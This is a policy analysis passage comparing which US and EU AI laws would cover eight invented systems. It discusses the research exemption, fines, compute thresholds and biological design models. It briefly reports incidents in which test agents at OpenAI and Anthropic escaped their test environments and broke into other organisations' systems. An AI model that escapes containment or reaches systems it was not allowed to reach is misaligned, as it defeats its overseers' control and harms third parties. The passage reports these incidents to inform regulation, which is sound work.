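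The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that internal use of a model might itself amount to placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble gives this some support, since it excludes a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a commercial chatbot could fail that test. A model used only for experiments has a stronger case for exclusion, though that case weakens if the model breaks into somebody else's system. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks case-by-case judgement is "not enough for legal certainty" and wants the Act updated if the exclusion turns out to be broad.

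Pistillo reads the Act as covering a model once the company's staff use it, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. He thinks research and testing before that first use are probably outside the Act. He supports this partly with the phrase "for own use in the Union", but that phrase concerns AI systems, so he has to connect the model to a system that the company has put into service. He suggests that the Act may cover a foreign developer if staff in the EU use the system's output. Under this reading, the Act would probably cover OpenAI's internal-only research model if employees were using it for ordinary work, but not if they had only tested it.

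Pistillo also notes that if a developer releases a model, the Act's risk duties cover the period before release too, so the Commission can look back at how the developer tested it. The question is harder when a model never reaches the market. A strict reading of the Act would give a company a legal reason to cancel a release after a serious accident, since it could then claim that the Act had never applied. Cancelling might be the safest decision for the public, but the company should still be responsible for the accident.

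The exemption also affects remedies. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, disputes that the office can keep models off the European market and told MLex that its powers go no further than fines. He seems to understate the office's power over released models, but he is nearly right about unreleased ones, because the office can't withdraw a model that the developer hasn't released. The office could still ask the developer to reduce the risk.

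### The Commission's questions and planned investigations

By early September the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Commission says its panel of scientific experts held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

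In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

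The maximum fine is 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in sales, that is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But OpenAI's breach came to light in July, before the Commission's power to fine took effect. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine on timing as well as on the research exemption, although the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

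### Should the law regulate development itself?

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that regulation should begin before a model is released. They note that the companies' procedures for the summer's test models were inadequate before any outsider had access, and that nobody had offered those models to the public with poor safeguards. Better containment might have stopped these agents, but no test environment is perfect, and a company that slows down alone fears falling behind its rivals. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

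Their strongest argument is about competition. A rule that binds every leading laboratory removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, which a voluntary promise can't do. But it would not bind laboratories in countries without such a rule, and the companies could cite those rivals as a reason to resist it.

The main opposing worry is that the rules will burden ordinary research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models and code alongside their papers may already come under the EU Act, even though it is meant not to interfere with science. These scientists could face the same rules as Google or Anthropic without the time, budget or expertise to comply.

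This is a serious objection to a carelessly written law, but it mostly concerns publication. A trigger based on release can cover a university researcher who shares a small model openly and miss a company that uses a far more capable one internally. Moving the trigger to the start of training would burden the researcher more only if the law applied to models of every size. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $7,000 buys about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a compute threshold would exempt nearly all academic work.

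Inside the large laboratories, the burden depends on whether the law regulates individual tests or the environments in which they run. Suppose a laboratory runs 2,000 risky tests a year and a regulator spends a day approving each one. That would take about nine full-time officials and constantly delay research. If the regulator instead spent ten days inspecting each of the laboratory's ten test environments, one official could do the work in half a year. Inspecting environments would also deal more directly with what went wrong in the summer, when agents reached systems they should not have been able to reach.

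A compute filter would still leave out some dangerous tests. Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that a laboratory could test very capable agents without reaching California's threshold. Rules for test environments could instead apply whenever a developer gives an agent hacking tasks, whatever the size of the model. Such rules would also cover a graduate student's small cybersecurity experiment, so the basic requirement would have to be easy to meet, such as disconnecting the test machine from the internet.

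## Which laws would cover eight test systems?

The table below applies seven triggers to the same eight systems and treats every law as if it were in force. Of the rules in the table, only SB 53, Connecticut's whistleblower provisions and the EU's rules for its systemic-risk class impose duties on 5 December 2026. The other enacted rules take effect on various dates in 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

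### The systems

All eight are invented, and some of the answers depend on the details assumed here.

- The *flagship* is a released language model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer earns $20 billion a year, spends $15 billion a year on AI and does business everywhere in the table. The developer's terms and advertising consistently rule out decisions about people and other high-risk uses.
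- The *efficient model* comes from the same company and is just as capable, but took only 5 × 10^25 operations.
- The *open model* took 5 × 10^24. A foreign developer with no US office publishes its weights for anyone to download.
- The *distilled model* is a small one that the flagship's developer trained from scratch on the flagship's outputs. It took 8 × 10^24 operations, including those used to write the training data, and it keeps most of the flagship's dangerous abilities.
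- The *biological model* took 2 × 10^24 operations, learned from DNA sequences and produces only DNA sequences.
- The *research model* took 2 × 10^26. The flagship's developer has never released it, but staff give it tools and let it work alone for hours.
- The *grid controller* has learned from past faults when to disconnect power lines before they overload. It uses no personal data.
- The *résumé screener* is a small specialised program that ranks job applicants. Some employers review its rankings carefully and others barely look.

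"Covered" means the system itself causes somebody to owe at least one duty, however light. Each cell also gives the clause that decides the answer.

| System | Colorado SB 26-189 | Connecticut SB 5 | California ADMT rules | SB 53 and RAISE | EU high-risk list | EU systemic-risk class | FRONTIER Act (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Not covered: no consequential decision | Covered: above 10^26 | Not covered: no significant decision | Covered: above 10^26 | Not covered: no listed use | Covered: above 10^25 | Covered: above 10^26 |
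| Efficient model | Not covered: no consequential decision | Depends: "frontier model" undefined | Not covered: no significant decision | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: no listed use | Covered: above 10^25 | Not covered: below 10^26 |
| Open model | Not covered: no consequential decision | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: no significant decision | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: no listed use | Depends: designation | Not covered: below 10^26 |
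| Distilled model | Not covered: no consequential decision | Depends: "frontier model" undefined | Not covered: no significant decision | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: no listed use | Depends: designation | Not covered: below 10^26 |
| Biological model | Not covered: no consequential decision | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: no significant decision | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: no listed use | Not covered: not general-purpose | Not covered: below 10^26 |
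| Research model | Not covered: no consequential decision | Covered: above 10^26 | Not covered: no significant decision | Covered: above 10^26, internal use included | Not covered: no listed use | Depends: research exemption | Covered: above 10^26, internal use included |
| Grid controller | Not covered: no personal data | Not covered: not a foundation model | Not covered: no personal information | Not covered: not a foundation model | Covered: safety component | Not covered: not general-purpose | Not covered: not a foundation model |
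| Résumé screener | Covered: ranking affects the outcome | Covered: ranking is a substantial factor | Depends: human involvement | Not covered: not a foundation model | Covered: recruitment is listed | Not covered: not general-purpose | Not covered: not a foundation model |

No law definitely covers more than three of the eight systems, and no law definitely covers the open model or the biological model.

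### The general-purpose models

The *flagship* and the *efficient model* are the clearest test of compute as a proxy for danger, because they are equally dangerous and differ only in how many operations it took to train them. SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act treat them differently. The company must publish a transparency report only for the flagship. Gluck points out that if the efficient model caused a serious accident, California would encourage the company to report it but not require it to, and New York would do neither.

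What looks like a drafting slip makes it unclear whether the Connecticut General Assembly's act protects an employee who warns her managers about the efficient model. The act protects safety staff who report a danger "due to a catastrophic risk", and it defines that risk as one posed by a "frontier model". But the relevant section defines only "foundation model" and "frontier developer". A court could decide that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in California, or any advanced model from a frontier developer.

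Whether a law covers the *distilled model* can depend on engineering choices. The model's 8 × 10^24 operations would cost about $5.6 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. That is just above the limit in the distillation clause of the New York State Senate's first version of RAISE, so that version would have covered the model. New York has since dropped the clause.

The company might also have made its small model by *pruning*, deleting the less useful parts of the flagship and training what remains on the flagship's outputs. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A pruned model is arguably a modified flagship, so its total would start at 3 × 10^26 and the law would cover it. The student trained from scratch starts at zero, even though customers might not be able to tell the two products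 apart.

How dangerous the *open model* is depends on how fast training methods improve. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, 5 × 10^24 operations in December 2026 would match about 10^26 in April 2025 (6^1.67 ≈ 20). The model would be roughly as capable as the first ones to cross California's threshold. In the EU it still counts as a general-purpose model because it is well above the 10^23 line, so its developer has some lighter duties. The duties for systemic risk would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

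Colorado's act has a gap that matters more for open models than for commercial ones. It excludes chatbots only if their usage policy forbids consequential decisions, and developers often publish open models under licences with no such policy. Suppose a landlord downloads the open model and uses it to rank prospective tenants. The landlord must give them notices and explanations, but the developer doesn't have to give the landlord any documentation, because it never offered the model for such decisions. The act requires the landlord to pass on details such as the sources of the data only to the extent that the developer supplied them, so a rejected tenant may learn little more than that software ranked her.

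### The research model

SB 53 and RAISE have nearly identical definitions, but they may differ on whether they cover a model used only inside the company, because RAISE requires a connection with New York and SB 53 has no such limit. If the company trained the research model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco use it, RAISE does not apply. Where RAISE does apply, it is slightly stricter. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to get the state's agreement before departing from the three-month schedule for its internal-use summaries.

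Both laws also require a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could argue that use by twenty researchers running experiments is not extensive, even if each runs a thousand copies of the agent.

New York narrowed its test for safety incidents when it amended the act. The first version counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a ..." as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that left its test environment and broke into another company's servers would probably have met that test. Under the amended act, as in California, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

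The three "covered" answers in this row assume that the model took more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's December disclosure makes it just as plausible that it did not. At 6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act would no longer cover the research model, and Connecticut's answer would become "depends".

### The grid controller and the résumé screener

Only the EU's high-risk list covers the grid controller, and only because the controller learned from data and its developer offers it as a safety component. A controller that followed fixed rules would not count as AI under the EU Act, though its failure could do as much damage. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and a joint task force of the two governments estimated that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout involved no frontier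 model or attacker, and one of its causes was a software fault that silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room.

American grid software is regulated even where AI laws don't cover it. After the blackout, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for grid operators, and those standards apply whether or not the software uses AI. The gap in the American columns is therefore partly due to other laws covering these systems.

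A utility's software could come closer to meeting Colorado's trigger if it used personal data, for example to choose which households to cut off for unpaid bills. Electricity is not one of the act's seven areas. A city-owned utility might count as an "essential government service", but a private one probably would not.

The decision laws exist for systems like the *résumé screener*. Only California's leaves open whether the screener is covered, because its rules do not apply to an employer whose recruiters properly review every application. Colorado's statute also describes careful review by a trained person, who must not "default to the system output", but it offers this review to applicants as a remedy after a refusal and does not make it grounds for exempting the employer. The attorney general's draft rules make that distinction less clear by letting employers use such review as evidence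 that the act does not cover them.

EU law would no longer cover a screener that only added up fixed points for keywords, but coverage under the American laws would not change. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules, so coverage under those rules does not depend on whether the program infers anything.

### Biological design models

The biological model is the only system in the table that no law covers. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They predict the next letter of a sequence, and can write new sequences by repeating the prediction. Researchers use them to find harmful mutations and to design enzymes and medicines. The worry is that someone could use them to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous.

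#### How much compute they use

The leading example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released with NVIDIA and several universities in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The approximation for language models gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Evo 2's training compute is about a forty-fifth of California's threshold and less than a quarter of the EU's. At the 2024 prices used for the other models, the chips for its training would have cost roughly $1.6 million. The start-up EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10^24 operations for ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024.

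Biological models need less compute because they learn one narrow subject. A general model that could help with the same work also has to learn subjects such as French, tax law and programming. A compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots will therefore also exclude a biological model that is among the best in the world at its task.

Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act apply only to *foundation models*, which must be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Evo 2's developer would have a good argument that it fails this test because its output is always DNA, even though biologists call it a foundation model and it can do many different things with DNA. New York's first version of RAISE did not require generality and would have covered a biological model that passed its compute and cost tests.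 In the EU, the Commission's criteria for general-purpose models call for output in language, images or video. The Commission can add only general-purpose models to the systemic-risk class, so it probably could not add a DNA model.

The result is odd because all these laws count help with a biological weapon among the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. They can apply to a biological model only indirectly. If a novice used one with the flagship's guidance, and that guidance contributed materially to the harm, the flagship's developer would have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. If an expert ran the biological model herself, no frontier model would be involved.

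#### What the 2023 threshold would have caught

Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's executive order set for biological models, and ESM3 with about 11 times. But President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 was released. The order's reporting requirement also applied to "companies", so the Arc Institute might have argued that, as a non-profit, it did not have to report.

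The threshold missed design tools such as RFdiffusion, which learn mainly from the three-dimensional structures of proteins and need far less compute. It also did not depend on what a developer left out of the training data. The Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. A model trained with the same compute on data that included them would be more worrying, but the order would have treated the two alike. The exclusion is not permanent protection, because anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further.

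#### How dangerous are they?

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could design simple structures such as toxins but could not design a new virus. They pointed to a shortage of suitable data and the laboratory work still needed to turn a design into a living agent. On this view, a duty on today's models would burden useful research and prevent little harm.

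Six months later, *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), from the Arc Institute and Stanford, described the first working viral genomes written by AI. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This is a long way from a new human disease, because the viruses infect only bacteria, their genomes are tiny, and the team started from a virus that biologists have studied for decades. But it does weaken the conclusion that AI can't design a virus. One of the models the team adapted, the original Evo, took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. That is a fifth of the 2023 threshold, so even that low limit would not have covered it.

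The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe were more worried than the Academies. In their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), they assessed 57 tools and put 13 in the category that most needs action. The two sides disagree mainly about what stops an attacker. A better design tool changes little if the hard part is growing and releasing a pathogen, but it could change a great deal if skilled laboratories are common and good designs are scarce. The evidence doesn't settle this, so the error counts below cover both possibilities.

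None of the frontier laws or bills in the table has a lower threshold for biological models. Two recent proposals would control data and DNA orders instead. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes tiered controls on the small share of new pathogen data that would most help a model design something dangerous, and would leave other data open. These controls would affect small models as well as large ones, but they can't withdraw data that scientists have already published. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. That check would apply to dangerous designs from any source, provided the screening can detect them.

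### Counting the errors

For *unfair decisions about people*, an ideal trigger would cover only the résumé screener. For *catastrophic risk*, it would cover the flagship, the efficient model, the distilled model, the research model and the grid controller, but not the résumé screener. Experts could reasonably disagree about the open model and the biological model. In each range below, the lower figure applies if both are harmless and the higher figure if both are dangerous. "Open" counts answers marked "depends".

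| Law | Unfair decisions: missed | Unfair decisions: covered needlessly | Unfair decisions: open | Catastrophic risk: missed | Catastrophic risk: covered needlessly | Catastrophic risk: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5–7 | 1 | 0 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1–3 | 1 | 2 |
| California ADMT rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5–7 | 0 | 1 |
| SB 53 and RAISE | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3–5 | 0 | 0 |
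| EU high-risk list | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4–6 | 1 | 0 |
| EU systemic-risk class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1–2 | 0 | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3–5 | 0 | 0 |

Colorado's trigger classifies all eight systems correctly for the purpose its legislators had in mind, but it could get all eight wrong if judged as a law against catastrophe. The frontier laws fail at Colorado's purpose because they miss the only system that makes decisions about people. They do better at their own purpose but still miss at least three of the five systems that clearly pose a catastrophic risk.

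Connecticut's low number of misses makes its act look better than it should, because the act has two unrelated triggers and the one for frontier developers brings only whistleblower protections. That trigger also causes the two errors for needless coverage under unfair decisions, though it wasn't written to prevent unfair hiring. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have identical scores because they cover the same two systems.

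The EU's two columns complement each other better than any other pair. Together they definitely cover the flagship, the efficient model, the grid controller and the résumé screener. Whether they cover the distilled model, the open model and the research model depends on what the Commission decides. Only the biological model is clearly outside both. Together, the enacted American laws in the table definitely cover the flagship, the research model and the résumé screener.

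These totals depend on which systems are chosen. Three of the eight are general-purpose models below 10^26 operations, which puts any law with that threshold at a disadvantage. A list with more large models would favour such a law. If the research model had used 6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would each miss four to six systems and cover only the flagship.
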